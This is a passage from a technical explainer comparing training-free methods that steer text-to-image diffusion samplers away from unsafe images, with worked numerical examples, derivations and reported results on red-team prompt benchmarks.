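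The state moves by 0.18, which is 0.6 of the shift, because the DDIM step multiplies the clean estimate by $\sqrt{0.36}$. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) writes the correction in this form, as the gradient at the clean estimate multiplied by the square root of the next signal level. This factor is much smaller early in sampling, so at a signal level of 0.01, only a tenth of the shift reaches the state.

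The next clean estimate, however, divides by the same factor, which restores the shift. If the generator predicted noise of 0.5 again, the next estimate would be (0.900 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.834, exactly the corrected value. In practice the prediction changes because the generator receives a different latent with the same prompt. If the prompt describes forbidden content, the new prediction can undo part of the correction, and the sampler may have to correct again at the next step.

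### Stopping at the clean estimate or going back through the generator

To find the gradient in step 5, the program works backwards from the score through CLIP and the decoder, and stops at the clean estimate. It could also continue through the generator to the noisy latent $z_t$. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) divides most training-free guidance methods into these two groups: corrections in data space, and corrections in noise space, which require backpropagation through the generator's prediction.

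The chain rule shows what the shorter route leaves out. For any loss $\ell$ computed from the clean estimate,

$$\nabla_{z_t}\,\ell = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_t}}\Bigl(I-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,J\Bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat z_0}\,\ell$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ holds the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the latent. To compute the term with $J$, the program has to keep the generator's intermediate results in memory and run backwards through its layers.

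*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses this full gradient. Its "forward guidance" multiplies the gradient by a strength and adds the result to the predicted noise, which lowers the loss in the next clean estimate. The loss can come from any differentiable model, such as a face recogniser or an object detector, and that model doesn't need retraining on noisy images. Yoon and colleagues use their clean-image classifiers for guidance in the same way.

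*Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) introduced the shortcut and measured the time and memory it needs to steer Stable Diffusion towards the style of a reference picture. With 100 steps on one graphics card, an unguided image took 13.9 seconds and used 10.8 GB of memory. The shortcut took 19.8 seconds and used 15.5 GB, while FreeDoM, which uses the full gradient, took 26.5 seconds and used 17.3 GB. Compared with FreeDoM, the shortcut cut the added time by more than half but the added memory by only about a quarter, because the program still has to work backwards through the decoder and the outside model.

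The full gradient also contains useful information. For an ideally trained generator, the derivatives of the clean estimate with respect to $z_t$ form the matrix

$$\frac{\sqrt{a_t}}{1-a_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_0 \mid z_t)$$

where the covariance describes how the possible clean latents behind $z_t$ differ from one another. Multiplying by this matrix favours changes that distinguish one plausible picture from another and suppresses changes that occur in none of them. For example, if the plausible pictures differ in clothing but share the same smooth background, the full gradient mostly changes the clothing. The shortcut has no such filter. If adding fine texture to the background would lower the harm score, the shortcut can add it.

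Even so, Bansal and colleagues found that guidance with the full gradient, called forward guidance, sometimes kept images realistic without meeting the condition, and that raising its strength made sampling unstable. They therefore added "backward guidance", the extra gradient steps on the clean estimate that Yoon and colleagues later adopted. Like the safe-for-work correction, these steps do not backpropagate through the generator. Together they produce a shift $\Delta$ that lowers the loss.

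Backward guidance then adjusts the noise as well. It replaces the prediction with

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta-\sqrt{\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}}\;\Delta$$

so that the shifted estimate and the new noise still combine to give the current latent. In the worked example, a shift of −0.3 raises the predicted noise from 0.5 to 0.673, and the next state is 0.6 × 0.834 + 0.8 × 0.673 = 1.039. The state has moved by only 0.041, compared with 0.18 in the safe-for-work sampler, which keeps the old noise prediction. A step size that works for one method may therefore be unsuitable for the other, even though both start from the same gradient.

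### The manifold argument

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues give a second reason for stopping at the clean estimate. Their update is a special case of the method of He and colleagues, who proved that, under certain assumptions, guided samples stay within the range of inputs the generator can handle.

An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, but realistic images fill only a thin surface in that space, a *manifold* of much lower dimension $k$. Noise moves images away from this surface. There are $d-k$ directions perpendicular to it, and the noise has variance $1-a_t$ in each, so almost all noisy images lie at a distance of about

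$$\sqrt{(1-a_t)(d-k)}$$

from a scaled copy of the surface. The generator learned from images near this distance, and its predictions become unreliable elsewhere.

If the clean estimate lies on the surface and the correction moves it along the surface, the corrected estimate is still a realistic image. Mixing it with the right amount of noise then puts the next state at the right distance. Correcting the noisy state directly does not guarantee this.

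The proof depends on three assumptions, none of which holds exactly for Stable Diffusion.

**The argument assumes the surface is flat.** The correction follows a tangent, the straight line that touches the surface at the current point. A tangent stays on a flat surface but moves off a curved one. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of length 0.1 ends only 0.005 outside the circle, but a step of length 1 ends 0.41 outside. The argument therefore supports small corrections better than large ones.

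In the proof, an optimal generator predicts exactly the noise added to each image, so its clean estimate is the original image. A real generator's early estimates, however, are blurred averages, not realistic pictures.

He and colleagues derive that, for latent generators, the gradient lies along the surface of realistic images. They assume a perfect autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that reproduce every realistic image without error, and that every latent decodes to a point on the surface. The second assumption does not hold for Stable Diffusion, which needs its denoising steps because most latents do not decode to realistic pictures. If it did hold, no correction of any size or direction could spoil a picture, and decoding random numbers would produce realistic images without denoising.

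Carvajal Reyes and colleagues state that the argument assumes a perfect autoencoder and a flat surface, and they observe some loss of quality in their corrected images. The argument therefore suggests that small corrections will do little damage, but it does not guarantee realistic output.

He and colleagues found mixed support for the shortcut. To measure how far guidance pushes samples off the surface, they compared its direction with the direction in which the generator's probability rises. DPS, a full-gradient method, deviated strongly at the start of sampling, while the plain shortcut deviated moderately towards the end. They also measured the realism of generated faces with KID, a distance between sets of images (lower is better). The plain shortcut scored 0.0473, slightly worse than FreeDoM at 0.0452. A version that made its changes in an autoencoder's latent space scored 0.0445, close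 to the 0.0442 for unguided images. The autoencoder seems to have helped more than the shortcut.

He and colleagues also bound the distance between a shortcut update and a full-gradient update with matching step sizes. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{1-a_t}/\sqrt{a_t}$, the same factor that multiplies errors in the clean estimate, so the two methods can differ most in the early steps.

Early corrections are also risky because of errors in the clean estimate. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares networks that predict the noise, the velocity used in flow matching, or the clean image directly. In its analysis, the pull back towards realistic images is weakest at high noise levels, where a noise-predicting network's clean estimate is least accurate.

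Lee and Lee tested this with a simple dataset of two crossed lines placed in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They compared three networks with the same design and training, which predicted the clean image, the velocity or the noise. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples from the clean-image network stayed on the lines, compared with 21.5% for the velocity network and 0.5% for the noise network. The guidance used the full gradient, so these figures do not apply directly to the safe-for-work sampler. But that sampler also relies on clean estimates from a noise-predicting generator, and those estimates contain the same amplified errors.

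Leaving the surface can also hide a failure of the safety measure. In a test with bird pictures, Lee and Lee found that a noise-predicting generator sometimes raised the classifier's score by adding patterns that scored well, instead of producing varied, realistic birds of the right species. Similarly, a harm score could fall because the forbidden subject has gone, or because the picture has acquired patterns that lower the score while the subject remains.

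### The algorithm of Tan and colleagues

Tan and colleagues place the correction after the ordinary step. For a diffusion model, their algorithm does the following at each step:

1. The generator predicts the noise with classifier-free guidance, which gives $\hat\epsilon$.
2. The sampler takes an ordinary deterministic step to a provisional next state, $\hat z_{t-1}$.
3. It estimates the clean image again, from $\hat z_{t-1}$ and the old prediction $\hat\epsilon$.
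4. The decoder turns the estimate into pixels, and the outside model gives the log-odds $H$ that the picture is harmful, which the program converts into the harm probability $p$.
5. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, the sampler keeps $\hat z_{t-1}$ and goes on.
6. If $p$ is greater than 0.5, the sampler puts random noise into $\hat z_{t-1}$ to obtain $\tilde z_{t-1}$, and then corrects it:

$$z_{t-1} = \tilde z_{t-1}-\lambda\,p\,\nabla_{\hat z_{t-1}}H$$

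The factor $\lambda p$ strengthens the correction as the harm probability $p$ rises. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 10$, the multiplier goes from 5 just above the gate to 10 when the outside model assigns a harm probability of 1.

#### What stays constant in the gradient

The second estimate in line 3 gives exactly the same clean image as the first, because the deterministic step combined the first clean estimate with $\hat\epsilon$ and the second estimate removes the same $\hat\epsilon$. In the worked example, it gives (1.080 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1.134, the original value.

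The second estimate is still necessary, because it expresses the clean image as a function of the new state:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{\hat z_{t-1}-\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}}$$

The generator computed $\hat\epsilon$ from the earlier latent $z_t$, so $\hat\epsilon$ is a constant when the program differentiates with respect to $\hat z_{t-1}$. The gradient is then simply

$$\nabla_{\hat z_{t-1}}H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}}\,\nabla_{\hat z_0}H$$

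The algorithm as written by Tan and colleagues uses the shortcut, so it needs no backpropagation through the generator. However, they introduce their guidance as a gradient with respect to the noisy image, which suggests the full gradient of Bansal and colleagues. To match the algorithm, an implementation has to treat the new state as a fresh variable. If it keeps the link from $\hat\epsilon$ back to $z_t$ and differentiates with respect to $z_t$, it will compute a different gradient that requires more computation.

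The two main methods use the same kind of gradient but scale it differently. With a multiplier $m$ on the gradient at the clean estimate, the safe-for-work sampler moves the next state by $m\sqrt{a_{t-1}}$ times the gradient. The algorithm of Tan and colleagues moves it by $m/\sqrt{a_{t-1}}$ times the gradient, a step $1/a_{t-1}$ times as large.

Suppose the log-odds have a gradient of 0.02 at the clean estimate in the worked example and the harm probability is 0.9, which makes the multiplier 9. Apart from the random noise, the update of Tan and colleagues lowers the state by 9 × 0.02 / 0.6 = 0.3, whereas a safe-for-work correction with the same multiplier would lower it by 9 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.108. At a signal level of 0.01, the first change would be 100 times the second. The method of Tan and colleagues therefore does most of its steering near the start, unless the outside model's gradient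 is much smaller for early, blurred estimates.

#### What the added noise does

Tan and colleagues say the random noise is meant for exploration, but give no formula for adding it. The old noise prediction still reflects the prompt and the path taken so far, so replacing part of it with new random noise can lead the generator to a different picture. The program should replace old noise rather than add more, because the total noise level has to remain right for the next step.

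Yoon and colleagues took their recurrence technique from Bansal and colleagues, who compute after each step

$$z_t' = \sqrt{\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}}\;z_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}}\;\epsilon'$$

where $\epsilon'$ is fresh random noise. This returns the image to the noise level it had before the step. In the worked example, the new state keeps a weight of 0.833 and the fresh noise has a weight of 0.553. The sampler then repeats the whole step. In their tests of Stable Diffusion, Bansal and colleagues used between 2 and 10 passes, and the running time rose in proportion. They found that repetition made images more natural when lowering the guidance strength had not helped. Tan and colleagues stay at the new noise level and go straight to the next step, so their added noise requires no extra run of the generator, but it also gives the generator no extra pass to repair the image before the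 next correction.

The algorithm computes the gradient, adds the noise, and then applies the gradient. If the noise changes the picture substantially, the correction may no longer point in the best direction. Tan and colleagues report that steering sometimes adds high-frequency texture, and suspect that sampling needs further constraints to stay on its ordinary deterministic path. Both the random noise and the correction move the state off that path, so either could contribute to the texture.

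### Which images each method favours

A steering method can also be described by the distribution of images it is meant to produce. Let $g(x)$ be the density of images that the generator produces for a prompt, and $p(x)$ the probability that a finished image is harmful. Two natural ways to make harmful images rarer are to divide $g(x)$ by $p(x)$ or to multiply it by $1 - p(x)$.

$$g_{\text{div}}(x)\propto\frac{g(x)}{p(x)^{\lambda}} \qquad\qquad g_{\text{mult}}(x)\propto g(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)^{w}$$

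Tan and colleagues define their safety energy as $\log p$, so their target is the model's distribution divided by $p$. Yoon and colleagues train a classifier to estimate $r = 1-p$ and multiply the model's distribution by $r$ to get what they call the "censored distribution".

The two targets lead to the plain subtraction and the guidance towards harmlessness from the first section. Since $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla H$, these corrections can be written in terms of the log-odds $H$:

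$$-\lambda\,\nabla\log p = -\lambda\,(1-p)\,\nabla H \qquad\qquad w\,\nabla\log(1-p) = -w\,p\,\nabla H$$

The table gives the values for a strength of 1.

| Target | Harm probability | Factor on the image's density | Factor on the log-odds gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by $p$ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Divide by $p$ | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiply by $1-p$ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Multiply by $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

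Both targets favour the safer of these two images over the more harmful one by a factor of 99. But division also favours an image with a harm probability of 0.0001 over one at 0.01 by a factor of 100, although both are almost certainly harmless. Multiplication treats those two nearly alike and instead distinguishes sharply between images at 0.99 and 0.9999. Division therefore corrects images that are already safe most strongly, and barely corrects the harmful ones that need it most.

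In practice, the algorithm of Tan and colleagues follows the multiplication target rather than the division target. It replaces $\nabla\log p$ with $\nabla H$, which removes the factor $1-p$, and then multiplies the strength by $p$. The resulting correction, $-\lambda p\nabla H$, is exactly the gradient of $\lambda\log(1-p)$, which is the correction for the multiplication target.

The gate at 0.5 changes the target once more. With no correction below the gate, the combined rule corresponds to

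$$g(x)\,\min\bigl(1,\;2(1-p(x))\bigr)^{\lambda}$$

Images with a harm probability of up to 0.5 keep their full weight, and above that the weight falls smoothly. Without the gate, a power of 10 would reduce the weight of an image with a harm probability of 0.3 to about 3% of its original value. The gate thus protects images that the outside model scores as somewhat suspicious but more likely harmless than not.

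#### Why the safe-for-work sampler needs its threshold

The safe-for-work sampler follows the division form, with the cosine $s$ in place of a probability. Its correction contains $\nabla s/s$, so for the same gradient, an image scoring 0.15 would get twice the correction of one scoring 0.30. Without a threshold, the sampler would disturb harmless images more than harmful ones. The threshold $\eta$ removes the correction for images that score below it. In effect, the target becomes $g(x)$ divided by a power of $\max(s,\eta)$, and images below the threshold keep their relative weights.

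This works for a cosine because $1/s$ changes little above the threshold. It would fail with a classifier that returns a probability. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues allow any outside signal with a gradient, so an operator might put such a classifier into their formula. The threshold would still protect safe images, but at a harm probability of 0.99 the correction would use only 1% of the log-odds gradient. The correction would therefore be weakest for the images with the highest harm probabilities. An operator with such a classifier should follow the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, which is strongest for those images.

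### Why the samplers miss their targets

These formulas describe finished images, but the sampler has to correct unfinished ones. For the multiplication target with $w = 1$, the exact correction at step $t$ is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,1-p(x_0)\mid x_t\,\bigr]$$

where the average covers all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. A sampler that scores the clean estimate uses $1-p(\hat x_0)$ instead. It takes the harmlessness of an average picture, when it needs the average harmlessness of many pictures.

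Suppose half of the possible finished images have a harm probability of 0.01 and the other half 0.99, so the average is 0.5. The clean estimate is a blurred mixture of these images, and the outside model might give it a harm probability of 0.2 or 0.8. If it gives 0.2, Tan and colleagues' algorithm would make no correction, although half of the possible outcomes are harmful.

A classifier trained on noisy images avoids this error because it learns the average directly. Yoon and colleagues explain that guidance with such a classifier approximately gives the censored distribution when the guidance weight $w$ is 1. They call the method a heuristic for weights above 1. The exact target then requires the average of $r^w$, which differs from the $w$-th power of the average. In the example with $w = 2$, the average of $r^2$ is 0.49, while the square of the average is 0.25. Yoon and colleagues say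 that there are "no mathematical guarantees" for guidance with a classifier on the clean estimate, even at a weight of 1.

The safe-for-work sampler and the algorithm of Tan and colleagues add further approximations. Both leave out the generator's derivatives and use a step size that sets how far the state moves, not the exponent in a target distribution. In the worked example, classifier guidance with a weight of 1 would move the next state by about 0.21 times the gradient, while the update of Tan and colleagues moves it by 5 to 10 times the gradient. Setting $\lambda = 10$ in their algorithm therefore does not make the sampler draw from $g(x)$ multiplied by the tenth power of a probability.

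Even an exact sampler would not exclude every harmful image. For example, 90% of the images generated from a prompt might have a harm probability of 0.99, and the other 10% a probability of 0.01. Multiplying by $1-p$ gives the two groups relative weights of 0.009 and 0.099, so about 8% of the samples would still come from the harmful group. A guidance weight of 2, which squares the factor $1-p$, reduces that share to about 0.1%. Red-teamers deliberately write prompts that create this imbalance, so a method needs to steer more strongly than Bayes' rule prescribes, even though stronger steering is more likely to push images off the manifold.

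## Other ways to apply an outside signal: written negatives, reference images, prompt embeddings and starting noise

Both main methods need the outside model's gradient, which some models do not provide, and their stronger corrections can damage the image. Other methods use the outside signal to write a negative prompt, replace it with a set of example images, or use it to change the prompt's numerical representation or the random noise from which generation starts.

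### Negative prompts written during sampling

A vision-language model that returns only text can still describe what is wrong with a clean estimate. Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, turn that description into a negative prompt. At 10 of the 50 denoising steps, their program shows the clean estimate to a vision-language model and asks for a short description of anything inappropriate. The sampler steers away from the answer, $n_i$, until the next query replaces it:

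$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr] - v\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n_i)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

This negative prompt has its own strength, $v$, unlike an ordinary one, but it requires the generator to make three predictions per step instead of two.

The outside model determines what to suppress and when. The generator still has to interpret the written negative, so this method depends more on the generator than a gradient correction does.

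Chang and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counted unsafe images with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. On P4D, a set of red-team prompts, the attack success rate fell from 96.0% to 8.6% at a strength of 25. They also measured how well images matched 100 harmless COCO captions, using the CLIP score, the average cosine between image and caption.

| Negative prompt | Strength | Attack success on P4D | CLIP score on harmless captions |
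|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.0% | 0.312 |
| Dynamic | 7.5 | 49.7% | 0.312 |
| Dynamic | 15 | 22.5% | 0.311 |
| Dynamic | 20 | 11.3% | 0.311 |
| Dynamic | 25 | 8.6% | 0.311 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 29.8% | 0.313 |
| Fixed | 15 | 5.3% | 0.296 |
| Fixed | 20 | 0.0% | 0.277 |

The paper claims that at least one dynamic setting dominates every fixed one, meaning it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The P4D results contradict this. At strengths of 15 and 20, the fixed prompt has a lower attack success rate than any dynamic setting, and at 7.5 it has a slightly higher CLIP score. That CLIP difference is too small to matter, so dynamic prompting at 15 is the better choice in practice. But only the fixed prompt brings the attack success rate down to about 5%, and doing so makes harmless images worse. Across all three red-team sets in the paper, a dynamic setting dominates only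 one of the nine fixed results.

Chang and colleagues also report a much lower FID for dynamic prompting (8 to 15) than for the fixed prompt (107 to 153). They do not state which images they compared with, but they probably used the unmodified generator's own images. The table gives no FID for that generator, and an FID of 8 against real photographs would be implausibly good for it, especially with 100 images, because small samples raise the FID. If the generator's own images were the reference, the low FID means that dynamic prompting leaves harmless pictures nearly unchanged. The high FID would not show that the fixed prompt makes them unrealistic, and the fall in CLIP score is better evidence of damage.

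At a strength of 7.5, dynamic prompting raised the time per image from 8.0 to 29.7 seconds. A fixed prompt took 12.0 seconds, as expected with three predictions per step instead of two. Dynamic prompting took 17.7 seconds longer than a fixed prompt, or about 1.8 seconds per query.

### Reference images in place of an outside model

An operator may have examples of unsafe pictures but no model that recognises them. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Safe Denoiser, which uses the examples themselves to steer generation away from unsafe pictures. It needs no gradient or written description of what to avoid.

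It starts from the ideal clean estimate, the average over all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$. Suppose every image is either safe or unsafe, and let $q$ be the probability that the one behind $x_t$ is unsafe. The overall average $m$ is then a mixture of the averages for the two groups:

$$m = (1-q)\,m_{\text{safe}} + q\,m_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe average gives

$$m_{\text{safe}} = m + \frac{q}{1-q}\,\bigl(m - m_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr)$$

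The generator supplies the overall average $m$. The sampler gets the safe average by moving $m$ away from the unsafe average, in proportion to the odds that the image is unsafe. Suppose a pixel has an overall average of 0.4 and an unsafe average of 1.0. If the probability $q$ that the image is unsafe is 0.25, the odds are one third and the safe average is 0.4 − 0.6/3 = 0.2. If $q$ is 0.01, the pixel barely changes. A sampler that used the exact safe average at every step would produce only safe images, in the same relative proportions as the generator does.

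Kim and colleagues have to approximate both unknown quantities. For the unsafe average they use a weighted average of $N$ reference images $x^{(n)}$:

$$\hat m_{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \omega_n\,x^{(n)}, \qquad \omega_n \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x^{(n)}\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

A reference image gets more weight when adding noise to it is more likely to produce $x_t$. In the text-to-image tests, a tuned width replaces $1-a_t$.

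Calculating the exact odds would require a comparison with all of the billions of safe training images. The program instead multiplies the average closeness to the reference images by a constant, and makes no correction when the result is below a threshold. It applies the correction only during roughly the first fifth of denoising, because a blend of reference images disturbs fine detail later.

With these changes, the theoretical guarantee no longer holds for text-to-image generation. The approximations alone would break it. The method also corrects only the estimate the generator makes without the prompt, and classifier-free guidance then steers the image toward the unsafe prompt.

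#### Results with red-team prompts

For nudity, Kim and colleagues used 515 reference images, generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4 and selected with NudeNet. They combined the method with *SAFREE* and with Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which subtracts, with varying strength, the prediction for a list of unsafe words. The table gives attack success rates, again measured with NudeNet.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
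|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD with Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| *SAFREE* | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| *SAFREE* with Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |

The largest gain came on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts don't explicitly mention nudity and so give a text-based method little to detect. Safe Denoiser alone reached 63.3% there, about the same as *SAFREE*. Combining the two works better than using either alone, so they seem to catch partly different images, but nearly half of these attacks still succeed against the combination.

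Reference images are most useful when no word describes the problem. Given the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", Stable Diffusion v1.4 imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which the prompt does not name. With four versions of the painting as references, the sampler removed the style and kept Barbie. This is a single illustrated example, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

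The method adds almost no time to image generation. On one graphics card, using 515 reference images raised the time per image from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds. But the operator has to collect and store the reference images, and possession of child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, so few operators could assemble a reference set for it.

#### Broad categories and side effects

Kim and colleagues also tested Safe Denoiser by itself, without prompts, with weaker results. With 1,000 pictures of women as references, the share of generated faces that a classifier labelled female fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%, whereas the exact safe average would have brought it to zero. The weights depend on the distance between images, not their meaning, so an image can belong to the unwanted category and still be far from every reference.

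A second test removed Chihuahuas from a generator of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The share of the generator's Chihuahuas that a classifier recognised fell from 68% to zero. But the classifier's accuracy on the other 999 classes also fell, from 76% to 14%, so the correction had ruined most of the pictures it should have left alone. This test applied the correction in the middle of denoising and without the threshold, and either choice could explain the damage.

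Harmless images came out much better in text-to-image tests with the threshold. Adding Safe Denoiser to *SAFREE* improved the FID against real COCO photographs from 25.29 to 22.55 and slightly lowered the CLIP score (multiplied by 100), from 30.98 to 30.66. In tests on a wider range of harms, with 3,000 references covering seven categories, adding Safe Denoiser to *SAFREE* lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image, as measured by Q16, from 0.153 to 0.144, but the probability rose slightly for illegal activity and for shocking content.

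### Changing the prompt embedding

Before denoising begins, a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, the *prompt embedding*. If the outside model provides a gradient but direct corrections do too much damage, a program can use the gradient to change the embedding and leave the picture to the generator. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do this with a safety function $g$, which is higher for safer images. With $c$ now standing for the embedding, the update is

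$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\,g\bigl(\hat x_0(x_t,c)\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the step size. The sampler checks the clean estimate during the middle part of denoising, makes the update only if the estimate is unsafe enough, and then takes an ordinary step with the new embedding. Later steps start from the changed embedding, so the updates accumulate.

The chain rule shows how the embedding affects the picture, and why the gradient is expensive:

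$$\nabla_c\,g = -\sqrt{\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}}\;\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat x_0}\,g$$

The embedding affects the clean estimate only through the predicted noise, so the program has to backpropagate through the generator and can't use the shortcut of the two main methods.

In return, the method can change the picture only by changing the embedding given to the generator, so it can't add arbitrary texture as a direct correction can. It can still go wrong if the updates move the embedding far from those of real prompts, because the generator wasn't trained on such embeddings.

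A theorem in the paper makes this more precise. For small $\rho$, the update adds the following term to the generator's score:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\Bigl\{\rho\,\bigl(\nabla_c\,g_t\bigr)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_c\log p(x_t\mid c)\Bigr\}$$

Here $g_t$ is the expected safety of the finished image. The product in braces is large for noisy images that become more probable when the embedding moves in the safer direction. The guidance therefore favours images that the generator is likely to produce from a safer prompt.

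This should matter most when the safety function ranks images correctly but is not a true probability, as with CLIP cosine similarity. Na and colleagues tested a two-dimensional example in which the safety function ranked points correctly but had the wrong shape. Guiding the data directly gave a distribution further from the correct one than guiding the condition did.

#### Quality and safety

The best evidence for moving the embedding is a comparison with direct guidance on 3,000 harmless COCO captions. Both versions ran with their nudity settings on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

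| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 23.22 | 31.96 |
| Direct guidance of the noisy image | 26.90 | 29.97 |
| Guidance of the prompt embedding | 22.00 | 31.14 |

The direct version uses the full gradient, following Bansal and colleagues. It differs from both the safe-for-work sampler and Tan and colleagues' algorithm, so the comparison does not show how much quality either method would lose.

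For nudity, the safety function was the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. On 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, embedding guidance raised the share of images without detected nudity from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on the settings. SLD reached 76%, but its images resembled the originals less, with a perceptual similarity of 0.65 against 0.84 to 0.90. These results favour embedding guidance because NudeNet was used both to guide the images and to score them. Na and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with an independent classifier, and embedding guidance still did better than the other methods at similar resemblance to the originals.

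For violence, they used CLIP's similarity to the phrase "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror", and GPT-4o judged the results. At the strictest setting, the share of acceptable images for 250 red-team prompts rose from 4% to 77% with SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and from 11% to 70% with FLUX, a flow-matching generator.

The method can also suppress one artist's style without removing others. When prompts named Van Gogh, guidance reduced the share of images in which GPT-4o recognised his style from 100% to 30%. GPT-4o's accuracy in recognising the styles of four other famous artists fell from 89% to 85%. The test used 20 prompts per artist, so a single image changes Van Gogh's figure by five percentage points.

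Memory is likely to be the main obstacle. Generating four images at once took 15.8 seconds and 8.2 GB without guidance. Guidance raised this to between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds and 45.4 GB. Half-precision arithmetic reduced the guided figures to between 14.0 and 35.0 seconds and 22.8 GB, with little effect on safety.

### Optimising the prompt and the noise over the whole run

A program can also wait for the finished image and, if it is unsafe, change the inputs and generate it again. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, proposed this in December 2024, before the other three methods. They treat the whole sampler as one function that turns a prompt embedding $c$ and a set of noise lists $z$ into an image $x_0$. The set contains the starting noise and the fresh noise for every step. They then minimise

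$$5\,\bigl(1-r(x_0)\bigr) + \lambda\,R(z)$$

where $r$ is the probability that the image is safe according to Q16. The term $R$ penalises noise that no longer resembles random draws from a normal distribution, because the generator makes poor images from such noise.

The program samples five sets of noise and starts with the one that gives the safest image. It stops if Q16 gives that image at least about a 50% probability of being safe. Otherwise it works backwards through all 50 denoising steps, adjusts the embedding and the noise, and generates the image again, up to 25 times. Q16 always receives a finished image, so the method avoids the errors that come from estimating the clean image partway through denoising.

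Peng and colleagues report that, for 331 prompts that usually produce inappropriate images, Q16 marked only 1% of the optimised images as unsafe, compared with 43% for Stable Diffusion v1.5, even though they took the safest of ten Stable Diffusion images for each prompt. The 1% is low partly because the optimisation loop runs until Q16 accepts the image. When four vision-language models judged the same results and two votes were enough to mark an image as unsafe, the figures were 5% for the optimised images, 31% for Stable Diffusion and 7% for SLD, also with the safest of ten. The difference between the optimised images and SLD is about seven images.

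The classifier also limits what the method can prevent. Q16 correctly classified only 45% of the images in a test set for explicit content, while a classifier that Peng and colleagues trained reached 94%. An operator concerned with nudity would need a classifier like theirs.

Changing only the prompt embedding left 3% of images unsafe but reduced the CLIP score to 20.8, compared with 27.3 for Stable Diffusion. Changing only the starting noise left 20% unsafe, with a score of 26.7. Changing both left 1% unsafe, with a score of 23.9. The embedding mostly determines what the picture shows, while the noise mostly determines how it looks, so changing the noise can remove some of the harm and the embedding has to change less.

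More than 60% of the prompts needed at most three rounds, which took under 20 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for one ordinary image. Peak memory for Stable Diffusion v1.5 rose from about 8 to 13 GB. On harmless captions the average time hardly changed, because the first image usually passed.

#### Generating several images and keeping the safest

The "safest of ten" procedure is itself a way to use an outside model that provides only a score. Peng and colleagues measured it with Q16 on the same 331 prompts:

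| Images per prompt | Unsafe, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Unsafe, SLD | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 42% | About 2.5 seconds |
| 10 | 43% | 9% | About 25 seconds |
| 20 | 35% | 5% | About 50 seconds |
| 40 | 23% | 3% | About 106 seconds |

All ten attempts are unsafe for 43% of prompts. If every prompt had the same 73% chance of an unsafe image, this would happen for only about 4% of them. So for many prompts nearly every image is unsafe, and making more attempts helps little. Selection works much better after SLD has made safe images more common.

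### Matching the method to the access and the budget

All these methods require control of the sampling code, except selection, which means generating several images and keeping the safest. Selection is therefore the only option for an operator who uses the generator through someone else's service. The overheads in the table come from different hardware and batch sizes, so each is comparable only with its own baseline.

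| What the operator has | Suitable method | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| An outside model that returns only text | Dynamic negative prompting | 29.7 seconds per image instead of 8.0 |
| Example images, but no outside model | Safe Denoiser | 0.02 seconds more per image |
| A score without a gradient | Selection from several images, preferably after another method | Ten times the generation time for ten images |
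| A gradient and ample memory | Embedding guidance | 23.9 to 50.8 seconds per four images instead of 15.8, and over five times the memory |
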